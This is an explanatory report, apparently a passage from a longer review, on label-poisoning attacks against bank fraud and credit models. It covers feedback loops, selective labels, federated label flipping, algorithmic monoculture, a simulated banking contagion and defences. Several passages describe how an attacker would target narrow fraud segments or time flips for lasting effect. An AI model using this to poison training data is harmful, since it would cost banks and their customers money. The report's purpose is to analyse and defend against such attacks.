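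Models and data suitable for studying label poisoning are available, but recent research has used them to study altered inputs instead. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tested a neural network and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on loans from the online lender Lending Club. It considers applicants who manipulate the information they submit, but it leaves the labels, which record who repaid, unchanged. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) trained graph networks to recognise laundering patterns while an attacker rewired a limited share of the transactions but left the labels correct.

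A label-poisoning test could reuse either set-up. A researcher might also train a deep model on the million account applications and flip only fraud labels, starting with a few dozen. Random and chosen flips would have to change the same number of labels and be compared over many training runs, and the test labels would have to stay correct. To show what the errors cost, the researcher would also have to assign each one an amount of money, which the usual measures of accuracy leave out.

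## How label errors spread and persist inside one organisation

A wrong prediction harms a bank only when the bank acts on it, but the harm can continue after the model is replaced if the results are used to train the next one. For example, an attacker might flip enough fraud labels on gift card purchases at one merchant to make a bank's fraud model misjudge them. Several steps lie between the wrong score and a lasting loss, and each can increase or reduce the error.

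### From a wrong score to a wrong decision

A threshold can turn a partial error in a score into a wrong decision. If a bank blocks only payments that score above 0.50, poisoning that lowers a fraudulent purchase's score from 0.80 to 0.40 lets the payment through. A threshold can also keep an error from changing the decision, since the bank would still block a payment whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.60. A good model gives most payments scores near 0 or 1, so a small shift changes few decisions.

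The bank repeats the mistake more often when it automates the decision. An investigator who misjudges gift card fraud gets only their own cases wrong, while an automatic rule gets every such purchase wrong until somebody changes it. A bank can limit this by sending uncertain payments, say those that score between 0.30 and 0.70, to an investigator, who would then see the purchase that scored 0.40. This review is weakest against the most thorough attacks. If the attacker had flipped 95% of the labels in the group, the purchase would score near 0.05 and nobody would look at it.

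Other models may take the fraud score as an input. If the bank uses it to set card limits, a fraudster whose purchases score low may also get a higher limit and be able to steal more. In a linear model that gives the fraud score a weight w, an error e in the score changes the output by w × e. The error grows if the weight is large or if the score also affects another input, such as a merchant rating based on average fraud scores. Independent inputs, such as income, reduce the error's effect.

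Retraining the card-limit model on reliable outcomes can teach it to discount a fraud score that has become uninformative. But the card-limit model will then be adjusted to a faulty input, and it may make new errors when the bank repairs the fraud model. Engineers may not know that the two models are connected. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work by Sculley and colleagues on systems that use a model's predictions without the knowledge of that model's engineers.

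### Outcomes the bank never sees

The bank's decisions also determine which labels it can collect, because a lender observes repayment or default only if it makes the loan (Wei, 2020, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*). *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they will return.

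Missing outcomes affect fraud and credit models differently.

| Decision | Truth | What the bank learns | Label it may store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approved | Borrower cannot repay | Default, often after many months | "Defaulted" |
| Loan refused | Borrower would have repaid | Nothing | None |
| Payment passed | Fraud, and the cardholder disputes it | The dispute | "Fraud" |
| Payment passed | Fraud, and nobody notices | Nothing | "Legitimate" |
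| Payment blocked | Legitimate, and the customer complains | The complaint | "Legitimate" |
| Payment blocked | Legitimate, and the customer gives up | Nothing | "Fraud" or none |

Wrong loan refusals tend to go uncorrected for longer than wrong approvals. If poisoning makes a lender approve 100 bad borrowers, many will default, and the defaults will supply correct labels for the next model. If it makes the lender refuse 100 good borrowers, none of them can prove the refusal wrong by repaying a loan, so the flipped labels stay in the training data with no new evidence against them.

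A wrong fraud label is more likely to be corrected if a victim complains. Cardholders often notice a stolen payment, but nobody disputes a transfer that launders money. If the bank investigates only high-scoring transfers, those made with a low-scoring laundering method may never be labelled correctly. Adam and colleagues cite a related theorem by Ensign and colleagues, which shows that if a city sends officers only where earlier patrols discovered crime, all the officers eventually go to the district that had slightly more crime to begin with.

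Missing outcomes also distort the tests that should reveal the error. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that testing credit models only on approved applicants systematically misstates their accuracy for all applicants. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to test data that come from the decision system the organisation wants to improve.

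A common statistical correction gives more weight to the kinds of case that are rare among the observed outcomes, but it cannot help with a kind of applicant the lender has never approved. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when the data record everything the decision-makers knew. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. For example, if every loan officer would refuse an applicant, the lender might treat that applicant as a likely defaulter. This would backfire if the officers agreed because they all followed the same poisoned score.

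Lakkaraju and colleagues use disagreement between decision-makers to test a model, with a method they call contraction. In lending, it would start with the most lenient loan officer, who approves perhaps 90% of applicants. The lender then removes the approved borrowers the model rates riskiest until only 80% of that officer's original applicants remain. It knows whether each of these borrowers repaid, so it can compare their default rate with that of borrowers approved by a stricter officer who accepts 80%. The comparison is fair only if the officers receive similar applicants. The method also requires several decision-makers, which a lender no longer has once one model makes every decision.

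### When the next model learns from the last one's mistakes

A feedback loop arises when a model's decisions shape the data used to train its successor. According to *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), this kind of loop does not exist if the same input and label would enter the dataset whatever the model decided. The loop can therefore be strong in lending, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay or default, and weak in card fraud, because the owner of a stolen card can report the theft whatever the model decided. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that the effects of a feedback loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

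A simple model, which is illustrative and not fitted to any bank, gives a sense of scale. Let m₀ be the error rate that a newly trained model would have without feedback, and let r be the share of one round's errors that returns in the next. The error rate in round t is then

mₜ = m₀ + r × mₜ₋₁.

Once the rate stops changing, m = m₀ + r × m, which gives m = m₀ / (1 − r).

| Retraining rounds | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
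|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 17.5% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 19.7% | 36.9% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 20.0% | 45.7% |
| Final level | 12.5% | 20.0% | 50.0% |

Feedback thus multiplies the original error, but the error levels off as long as r is below 1. If an attack raises the error rate by five points in a single round, the increase fades by itself, falling below 0.2 points after five rounds at r = 0.5 and after 15 rounds at r = 0.8. But if the flipped labels stay in a file that the bank uses every time it retrains, they keep m₀ higher in every round. Raising m₀ from 10% to 12% lifts the final error rate from 20% to 24% at r = 0.5, and from 50% to 60% at r = 0.8.

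Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a bound of the same form. In their setting, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. They measure a bias, such as the share of pictures that the model labels as dogs. If training never increases the bias in the data by more than δ, the total increase stays below

δ × (m + k) / m.

The bound equals δ / (1 − r), where r = k / (m + k) is the share of new labels that the model supplies. When that share is 80%, the bound is 5δ.

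Systems vary greatly in how close they come to the bound. Taori and Hashimoto trained an image classifier on data in which half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of "dog" predictions had grown by only 0.8%, and overall accuracy had improved because the dataset was larger. They also tested a model that labels people and activities, on activities for which about 70% of the labels were female. The initial model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this had risen to 97%, and it still reached 95% when people supplied half the new labels.

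The first classifier roughly reproduced the proportions in its training data, which kept the loop stable, while the second exaggerated them. A model that always picks the most likely answer can turn a 70% majority into nearly all of its outputs. Similarly, a bank whose threshold is above 40% treats every payment with a 40% chance of fraud as legitimate.

That difference also exposes a weakness of the simple model, which uses one r for all errors. Scattered wrong labels on common payments tend to disappear in the next round because correct labels outnumber them. But if the fraud model passes every fraud of one type and nobody reports them, nearly all of those errors return. The average r could be 0.2 even if r is close to 1 for a small group of errors.

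### Simulated and real loops

The closest experiments come from medicine. Adam, Chang and colleagues (*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, 2020) used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays to simulate a model that predicts death. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction. In the simulation, they changed such patients' labels from "survived" to "died" and retrained the model with the changed labels.

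A model updated every year did much better than one trained only on the first two years of data when there was no feedback, but did worse when there was. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of ranking quality, stayed level while the false-positive rate kept rising. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but it put too many of them above the threshold.

Resetting the threshold did not solve the problem. After each update, the researchers chose a new threshold that brought the false-positive rate on the stored data back to its target. But some of the stored labels were already wrong, so some false alarms counted as correct predictions, and the false-positive rate on untouched test labels kept rising. A bank that checked its model only against stored labels could miss the same kind of increase.

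The 2022 study by Adam and colleagues varied the conditions and added a credit-risk dataset. It focuses on false alarms but notes that the same reasoning holds when missed cases change the labels instead. That version suits fraud better, because the bank may record a missed fraud as legitimate. The focus on false alarms is a poorer match for lending, where a wrongly refused borrower usually gets no label. The credit simulation would fit a lender that labels refused applicants as defaulters.

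The choice of threshold affected long-run performance. On the credit data, the threshold with the best F1 score wrongly flagged 36% of the good cases, so a loop would start with many errors. On the hospital data, it wrongly flagged 19%. A threshold that lowered this to 9% gave better results in the long run, though its F1 score was slightly lower at first. Larger networks deteriorated more than smaller ones when the initial false-positive rate was high, which is consistent with their greater capacity to memorise wrong labels.

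These simulations assume that every error of the relevant kind becomes a label unless the researchers specify otherwise, so they describe a bad case. Evidence from deployed systems is scarcer. Adam and colleagues cite a case that involved no attacker. Malik's 2020 analysis of Zestimate, the house-price model of the property website Zillow, found that the model amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices after overestimating them.

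Correct predictions can also distort the data used to train the next model. If a bank identifies a borrower as risky and reschedules the loan, the borrower may repay, which will make such borrowers look safe in the bank's records. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) show in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that when a score already guides interventions, the score that replaces it can give wrong probabilities. They name credit risk as one area where this can happen. So a bank whose model drifts can't assume that someone has poisoned the labels.

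### The claim of lasting financial harm

In their survey, Zeng and colleagues argue that "small algorithmic perturbations can amplify into persistent, system-level financial harm". They reason that financial models trigger chains of automatic actions, with few chances for people to intervene, and that later models reuse the outputs. Each link is plausible, and the experiments on feedback support the last one. But they draw the argument from other papers and do not measure how an error moves through a working financial firm. In their conclusion, they describe manipulation that persists across updates as "insufficiently understood".

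The survey rates the systemic risk of label flips "medium", below changes to inputs ("high") and injected examples ("very high"). Zeng and colleagues base this ranking on judgement rather than measurement. They reason that changing labels requires access to historical data or to the people who annotate it, whereas an attacker can submit a few new examples while a model keeps retraining. According to the survey's table, label attacks gain strength mainly in models that feed their own forecasts back as inputs. Neither model in the two label experiments it covers, a share-trading network and an insurance-fraud model, does this.

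As evidence of persistence across updates, Zeng and colleagues cite a test in which the error rate rose from 0.73% in round 10 to 30% in round 15. The original experiment was very small. Zhan, Zhang and Zhou describe it in *Effectiveness Evaluation of Black-Box Data Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Models* (2024). They generated 200 artificial points with two features each, trained a small network on 100 of them and used the rest to check it. The attacker injected five malicious points per round, and each update fitted the network to the new points.

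| Attacks | Points injected in total | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0% |
| 5 | 25 | 0.21% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.73% |
| 15 | 75 | 30% |

The attacker was adding points throughout, so the jump may not be a small error suddenly reinforcing itself. By round 15 the attacker had added 75 malicious points, compared with 100 original training points. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the attacker had stopped after round 10, so it doesn't test whether the error persists.

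It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Zeng and colleagues call them misclassification rates, while Zhan and colleagues label the column "Attack result" and discuss it as the attack's success rate. With 100 test points, each error would add 1 percentage point, so 0.21% and 0.73% can't be error rates from a single test on those points. They may be averages or shares of the plotted area.

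Zeng and colleagues suggest that the method could transfer to credit and fraud models, where slowly injected label errors might shift decisions while accuracy appears stable. In the experiment, however, the attack had little effect while it was inconspicuous, and an error rate of 30% would be hard to miss. The result does support the narrower point that each new example has a lot of influence on a model updated on a few at a time.

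### What slows the loop

Human review has the best experimental support. In the 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, sceptical doctors greatly reduced the rise in false alarms. The 2022 study compared two models. One had a 20% false-positive rate, and people corrected a random half of its errors. The other had a 10% rate and no correction. About the same number of errors entered each model's first update, but the corrected model deteriorated much less. Raising a threshold removes only the errors close to it, while random correction also removes some that the model made with high confidence.

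This is a reason for a bank to have investigators check a random sample of all payments as well as the uncertain ones. Real reviewers may do worse than the simulated ones, whose corrections did not depend on the model. An investigator who sees a low score may look less carefully, which researchers call automation complacency. Hiding the score during these checks would help keep the label independent of the model.

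Waiting for reliable outcomes also lowers r. If cardholders eventually report 900 of 1,000 missed frauds, but only 700 within the first month, a bank that trains on month-old payments will store 300 wrong labels, while one that waits for the later reports will store 100. However, waiting also delays the model's training on new kinds of fraud.

In the 2020 simulation, models updated only on the newest data deteriorated fastest, and keeping the original training data slowed the deterioration. The original labels dated from before the model was in use, so its errors could not have affected them. Earlier research on similar hospital data had recommended retraining on the latest year alone, because models retrained this way adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system. Keeping old labels also doesn't protect a model if those are the labels the attacker flipped.

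A bank can leave out labels that the model may have influenced. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, examined retraining after real clinical use and concluded that removing such outcomes may help. Adam and colleagues found that simple rules for discarding suspect examples were surprisingly competitive with more elaborate methods for learning from wrong labels. But discarding examples can leave a gap in the training data where the model has been making errors.

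To fill that gap, a lender can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it lends $5,000 each to 200 of them and 30% default without repaying anything, it loses $300,000 in principal but learns how 200 such borrowers behave. Sculley and colleagues proposed related experiments for models that influence their own data. Adam and colleagues object that doctors would not accept random decisions about patients. A bank that knowingly let suspicious payments through would face a milder form of the same objection.

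Challenger models, staged release and rollback are common controls on new software and models, but none of the experiments above measures how well they contain label poisoning. A challenger, which is a second model that scores the same cases as the one in use, helps only if it doesn't share the error, so one trained on the same poisoned labels may be useless. A frozen older version is an alternative that needs no further training, and the 2020 simulation suggests that it can outperform a model in a feedback loop. Disagreement between the older and current models could equally result from a change in fraud, so investigators can use it to choose which cases to examine but not to decide which model is right.

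Before release, developers sometimes run a model on real cases and record its predictions without acting on them. This can expose ordinary errors, but Adam and colleagues point out that it can't reveal a feedback loop, because the predictions don't change any outcomes. In a staged release, the bank lets the new model decide a small share of real cases, which limits both the immediate losses and the number of labels the model can affect. A staged release may still miss a narrow attack. If a bank has 2,000 frauds a month, and 40 of them are gift card purchases at the targeted merchant, a release to 5% of customers would include about 100 frauds, only two of them from that merchant.

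Feng notes in *Learning to Safely Approve Updates to Machine Learning Algorithms* that the statistical tests currently proposed for approving updates in healthcare can control the rate of wrong approvals only if the data do not change over time. Fraudsters change their methods constantly, so a bank's data are unlikely to meet that condition.

### Removing a poisoned model's effects

Rolling back to an earlier version of the model can stop the wrong decisions within minutes if that version is clean, but it does not repair the data. If an attacker began flipping a bank's fraud labels in January and the bank discovers this in June, returning to December's model leaves the flipped labels in storage, along with frauds that the poisoned model passed and nobody reported. Retraining the fraud model on this data would bring the error back. The bank may also have retrained its card-limit model on the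 bad scores in March, and rolling back the fraud model would not correct that.

A full repair therefore has to start with the labels. The bank needs to know who or what set each label, when it changed, and which version of the model made the decision behind it. Adam and colleagues noted in 2022 that without such records, human errors can no longer be separated from the model's. Taori and Hashimoto describe a similar precaution at Google, where researchers began watermarking their translation model's output to avoid training on it later. A bank could more simply store the source of each label beside it.

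Zeng and colleagues write that poisoned associations are hard to remove because they lie deep in a model's parameters. This is a good reason not to rely on further training of the poisoned model, since clean data may weaken a false rule only gradually. The problem matters less if the bank can train a new model from random starting parameters, because a network trained only on corrected labels inherits nothing from the old one. Finding all the labels that need correcting is the hard part. The bank must then reset its thresholds and retrain every model that learned from the faulty scores, retraining each one before any model that uses its output.

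Some of the missing information can't be recovered. Investigators can reopen a payment from February and establish that it was fraudulent, but no record shows whether a borrower refused in February would have repaid. The lender can invite those applicants to apply again, but by then some will have borrowed elsewhere and others' finances will have changed.

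## How one corrupted source can affect many institutions

A bank can investigate and relabel its own records, but it may not have access to the labels of a supplier or another bank. If several banks rely on the same false labels, they can make the same mistakes at the same time, and each may be unable to find the cause on its own.

### Shared models, shared labels and joint training

The simplest way for banks to share an error is to buy the same model. Suppose a software vendor trains a fraud model and sells it to 40 banks. An attacker who flips enough of the vendor's labels on gift card purchases at one merchant changes the scores at all 40 banks without accessing any bank's systems. The banks may still act differently on those scores, with one blocking payments that score above 0.5 and another blocking those above 0.3. A bank can also retrain the model on its own correctly labeled records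 to counteract the false labels, but a bank that sees little gift card fraud has few records that would help.

Banks can also share labels but train their own models. In a fraud consortium, members report confirmed frauds to a common database, and all of them train on it. FINOS describes a similar dependence on outside data, including credit references and the watchlists that banks use against money laundering. Using different network designs gives banks limited protection against false labels in a common database, because the same wrong label can be the most common one among similar examples in every bank's training data.

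A dishonest member's influence depends on how much of the relevant data it supplies. If 20 banks each supply an equal share of the group's gift card fraud cases, one bank that mislabels all of its own corrupts only 5% of the total. If that bank supplies 60% of the cases, most of them are mislabeled, which affects every member.

Banks that can't pool customer records can use federated learning to train a joint model. If one bank flips the labels in its own data, all the others receive the resulting model.

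### When members of a joint model flip their labels

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 50 participants. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five participants, sent them the current model and averaged the updated models they returned. Hostile participants relabelled all their dog images as cats but otherwise followed the rules.

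When 20% of participants were hostile, the share of dog images in the test set that the model recognised fell by about 25 percentage points. With 30% hostile it fell by about 50 points, and with 40% hostile the model recognised no dogs. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because dogs made up a tenth of the images and the attack barely affected the other classes.

The local majority rule would not predict a complete failure at 40%, since most dog labels were still correct. The random choice of participants may explain part of the failure. When 20 of 50 participants are hostile and the server picks five, hostile participants form a majority in about 31% of rounds. The server also averages models that were each trained on one participant's labels, which differs from training one model on all the labels.

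The timing of the attack also mattered. When hostile participants took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and usually finished about as accurate as an unattacked one. When a participant leaves, their false labels are no longer used in training, whereas flipped labels in a central database stay until somebody corrects them. Attacks late in training did more lasting harm. The model recognised 57.5% of dogs if the final round included a hostile participant and 73.1% if it did not.

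In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) started with a model that already classified sketches with about 97.7% accuracy. Ten participants then trained only its last layer for 50 rounds, and the hostile ones relabelled their circle sketches as donuts. The number of hostile participants was a poor predictor of the damage because the participants held different mixtures of sketches.

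| Hostile participants (of 10) | Share of all circles relabelled | Test circles classified as donuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 97.8% |

Five hostile participants had no success because they held few circles, while three who held most of the circles reached a success rate of 12.6%. That is low for a group in which nearly two thirds of the labels were wrong. The attackers had to overcome what the model had already learned, and their success rate was still rising when training stopped. Most of the test circles had also been used to train the original model, which may have made them harder to flip. Each row comes from a single run.

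A joint fraud model would probably have similarly uneven data, because one bank might issue most of the gift cards and another handle most of the business transfers. The dishonest bank's share of the data on a particular type of fraud would then matter more than the number of banks taking part.

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants. The hostile participants grouped the ten classes into five pairs and swapped the labels within each pair, so all their labels were wrong. Without a defence, accuracy was 74.3% with 10% of participants hostile, 61.0% with 30% and 44.2% with 40%. When the 40% flipped only half of their labels, picking new ones at random in each round, accuracy was 71.9%. About 20% of all labels were then wrong, so the small loss fits what earlier experiments found for scattered errors.

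Uneven data also make dishonest participants harder to identify. A server could ask each participant how well the joint model predicts its labels and exclude those that report poor results. When Rahman and colleagues tried this on very uneven data with no attackers, the server wrongly excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 participants. Their own method, which accounts for each participant's mix of classes, excluded none. But when 40% of participants were hostile and falsified their reports, it found only one of the 24 attackers across three runs. A consortium of specialised banks could face the same difficulty.

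These experiments all used images or sketches. The survey by Zeng and colleagues lists attacks on federated credit and fraud models. Those attacks manipulate the updates directly or plant triggers, so they do not show how much a bank could achieve by flipping labels alone.

### Why shared errors differ from separate ones

Suppose three lenders each approve 5% of bad applications, meaning those from people who will not repay. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three approve the same bad application is

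0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%,

or one in 8,000. If they use the same model and threshold, it is 5%, or one in 20.

If 100 bad applicants apply to all three lenders, the lenders together approve about 15 loans on average, whether or not they share a model. With separate models, those loans go to about 14 different people. With a shared model, five people get three loans each. An applicant who wants only one loan therefore has a better chance with separate models (14.3%) than with a shared one (5%). A shared model helps someone who wants to borrow from every lender, or a fraudster who wants to repeat one kind of undetected payment at as many banks as possible.

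Most real cases would lie between these extremes. If c is the chance of an error common to all three lenders, and e is each lender's chance of a separate error otherwise, the chance that all three fail is

c + (1 − c) × e³.

If one percentage point of each lender's 5% error rate comes from a common source, the independent error rate e is about 4.04%, and all three lenders approve the same 1.01% of bad applications. Sharing a fifth of the errors therefore makes a joint failure about 80 times as likely as it would be if all errors were independent.

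Lenders can also fail together without sharing anything, because some applications would mislead any model. Suppose a tenth of bad applications are hard to detect, and each lender approves 41% of the hard ones but only 1% of the others. Each lender still approves 5% of bad applications overall. Even if the lenders decide independently on each application, all three approve 0.69% of the bad ones.

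| Situation | Bad applications that all three lenders approve |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.0125% |
| Separate models, but a tenth of applications are hard | 0.69% |
| A fifth of errors have a common source | 1.01% |
| One shared model and threshold | 5% |

A regulator who saw a joint failure rate of 0.69% could therefore mistake failures caused by hard cases for a shared fault, unless the comparison accounted for how hard the cases were.

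### Evidence on algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for heavy reliance on one algorithm, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of a group's decisions even if it is more accurate than the alternative for each member alone. This can happen without an attack or sudden fault.

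*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring joint failure by dividing the observed share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if the models' errors were independent. For the three lenders that share one model, this ratio is 5% / 0.0125% = 400.

The researchers ran experiments on several datasets, including 1,000 German credit contracts. They trained one model to predict whether a loan was good and another to predict whether the amount was above 2,000, using either the same contracts for both models or different contracts from the same source. Across the datasets, training on the same examples generally led the models to fail more of the same people, though there were exceptions. Each model's error rate was nearly identical either way, so a lender that tested only its own model would not have noticed the difference.

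The models in that experiment shared borrowers' details but not labels, because they predicted different outcomes. Members of a fraud consortium share both, so poisoned labels in the consortium's database might make their models' errors more similar than those in the experiment. However, the experiment did not include any flipped labels.

Sharing a pretrained model had less consistent effects. On photographs of faces, models built on CLIP failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch did. Among the CLIP models, these shared failures were more common when the researchers trained only a final layer than when they adjusted the whole network. Two banks that start from the same base model will not necessarily make the same errors, and how much of the model they retrain can affect how similar their errors are.

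The best evidence from real use comes from hiring. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all of which models from the vendor pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model recommended whether the employer should consider them. Forty-two of the vendor's models served more than one company.

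Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the ten decisions were independent, only about 0.016% of these applicants would be rejected every time. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the shared vendor, because some people apply for jobs that suit them badly and some positions reject more people than others. The researchers made a fuller comparison and still found more repeated rejection than chance would predict. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, repeated rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

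They also simulated what would have happened if everybody had applied for every position, and found that each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. Although the models came from one vendor, they differed enough to prevent universal rejection because the vendor trained them on different employees. Banks that adapt a common fraud model to their own customers might gain similar protection.

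*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) urges caution about all such measurements. The researchers examined the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Measured by earlier methods, such models agreed far more than their accuracy would explain. When the researchers also allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases agreement fell slightly below the expected level.

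But adjusting for how hard each question is can hide a shared fault. The researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' mistakes, so a question that every model gets wrong looks hard even if the models have a common flaw. Random forests trained to predict income seemed to err independently when the researchers compared them only with one another, but adding other types of model revealed the errors they shared. Similarly, if every bank in a comparison bought the same poisoned fraud model, the fraudulent payments it missed could look impossible to catch, and finding the fault would require a model trained on other labels.

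### A simulated banking crisis

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) extends the argument from shared errors to bank failures. Leytes, who works at NICE Actimize, a seller of software for fighting financial crime, simulates an attack on one of 60 AI vendors that serve 220 banks. The network contains about 2,500 links between vendors and banks and 1,400 financial exposures between banks. A few vendors serve most of the banks, and 194 banks rely on the most connected one.

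In each daily step, a compromised vendor has a 10% chance of infecting each other vendor that shares a bank with it, and an 18% chance of recovering. It can also damage the banks it serves. The probability of damage depends on how much of the bank's AI work goes through the vendor and how heavily the bank relies on AI. Each time a bank is damaged, its impairment score, which ranges from 0 to 1, rises by between 0.10 and 0.35.

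Once a bank's impairment reaches 0.40, its financial partners begin to suffer losses. For each exposure, the loss is

exposure × 0.55 × impairment.

For example, if a bank has a $10 billion exposure to a partner with an impairment of 0.5, it loses $2.75 billion. A bank defaults when its total losses of this kind exceed 94% of its capital. A bank with $200 billion in assets and capital equal to 13.5% of its assets could absorb about $25.4 billion, so it would default if it had the same exposure to ten partners with that impairment.

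The table shows average results by the criticality score of the first compromised vendor. Leytes draws each vendor's score at random and links high-scoring vendors to more banks.

| First vendor compromised | Vendors affected at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Bank defaults | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly critical | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Moderately critical | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
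| Less critical | 6 | 12 | 0 | $0 |

The largest average loss was about a quarter of the simulated banks' combined capital. When Leytes simulated the compromise of ten less critical vendors at once, only about 27 banks were impaired and losses were close to zero. In this model, an attack on one vendor with many customers does far more harm than attacks on several vendors with few customers.

These numbers are not estimates of what label poisoning could do. Leytes generated all the data artificially, did not fit the model to any country, and warns against treating the results as forecasts. The simulation also treats an outage, a tampered model and a data theft alike. Leytes mentions poisoned updates as one way to compromise a vendor, but the simulation does not include labels, training or any particular type of wrong decision.

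Leytes's model assumes that vendors can infect one another because they share a customer, which fits label poisoning especially badly. False labels at one vendor would reach another only if the two exchanged data or models. An average vendor shares banks with 41 others, so the model's parameters imply that one compromised vendor could infect nearly 23 more before it recovers. Leytes acknowledges that real attacks move between vendors through shared code and login systems.

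The other weak assumption is that a bank with impaired AI systems immediately causes losses for the banks exposed to it. A bank whose fraud model misses some stolen card payments can usually still repay its debts. The exposed banks would lose money only if its losses grew too large for it to repay them, or if they panicked and sold its debt at a discount. The simulation leaves out how bad predictions lead to lost money, the step that label-poisoning experiments might help to measure.

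The speed is also doubtful. In the paper's main example, infections among vendors peak on day 5 and impairment among banks peaks on day 12. But a vendor must first train a new model on the flipped labels and deliver it, and bad loans may then take months to default. In the simulation, the attack also ends at the source when the vendor recovers, but a vendor that restores its software and keeps the flipped labels could release another poisoned model.

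Leytes also trained a system to identify vendors whose compromise would cause a cascade. It scored 0.817 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, only slightly better than an ordinary random forest, which scored 0.805. Both learned from labels that the simulation generated from its assumptions, so the scores are weak evidence of how well either would identify such vendors in reality.

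### The case against a banking crisis

Banks differ in their customers, thresholds and models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* reviews earlier research showing that equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person. A narrow set of flipped labels might therefore mislead one bank and have no effect on another. These differences protect banks most when their labels come from separate sources, and much less when their models are trained on the same poisoned database.

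*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the dangers of monoculture have been overstated. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that formalised the idea of algorithmic monoculture. One of their arguments is that a shared hiring algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If all employers rank candidates in the same order, the first hires the top candidate and the next hires the runner-up, so about as many people find work as before. They extend this argument to lending, since lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a hiring market and also concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave threat to overall welfare.

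Lenders that wrongly refuse one good borrower may lend the money to another, so total lending may not fall. But there is no fixed limit on how many fraudulent payments banks let through, and a fraudster can use the same weakness on the same day at every bank that has it.

They also argue that problems may be easier to find and correct when a single algorithm makes all the decisions, which applies directly to poisoning. If 40 banks use one vendor's model, the vendor can compare complaints from all of them and replace the model everywhere. A type of fraud that causes three losses at each bank might go unnoticed at any one bank but would appear 120 times in the combined records. This advantage depends on the banks reporting their losses and on the vendor having correct labels for them.

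Separate models have an advantage in discovering mistakes through experience. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, several groups that learn separately are more likely to identify the better of two options than one group that shares all its information, if everyone chooses what currently looks best. In lending, a bank with a different model may approve borrowers whom its competitors wrongly refuse, and their repayments provide evidence of the error. If every bank relies on the same poisoned model, all of them may refuse those borrowers. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, however, a single system could match or outperform separate ones if it combined their initial information. A vendor could try something similar by combining models trained on independent sources of labels, although the researchers doubt that such combinations are always practical.

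Capital provides a further buffer. A bank with $200 billion in assets and a capital ratio of 13.5% has $27 billion of capital. If a poisoned vendor model let through an extra $50 million of card fraud, the bank would lose less than 0.2% of that capital. Even if this happened at 40 such banks, the combined loss of $2 billion would be serious for the industry but would not by itself make any of them fail. Credit models could do more damage because loans are larger, but a lender replaces its loans gradually and can stop using a model once defaults rise. This slow turnover limits losses only if the lender notices the problem in time, and it may approve bad loans for months before the first ones default.

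There is also no known case of poisoned labels causing losses at several financial institutions, which is weak evidence against predictions of a crisis. The more plausible danger is that many customers of one fraud-detection vendor repeatedly suffer the same narrow kind of loss. That would become a banking crisis only if the losses were much larger, or if depositors and other banks lost confidence and withdrew their money.

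### Official warnings and legal duties

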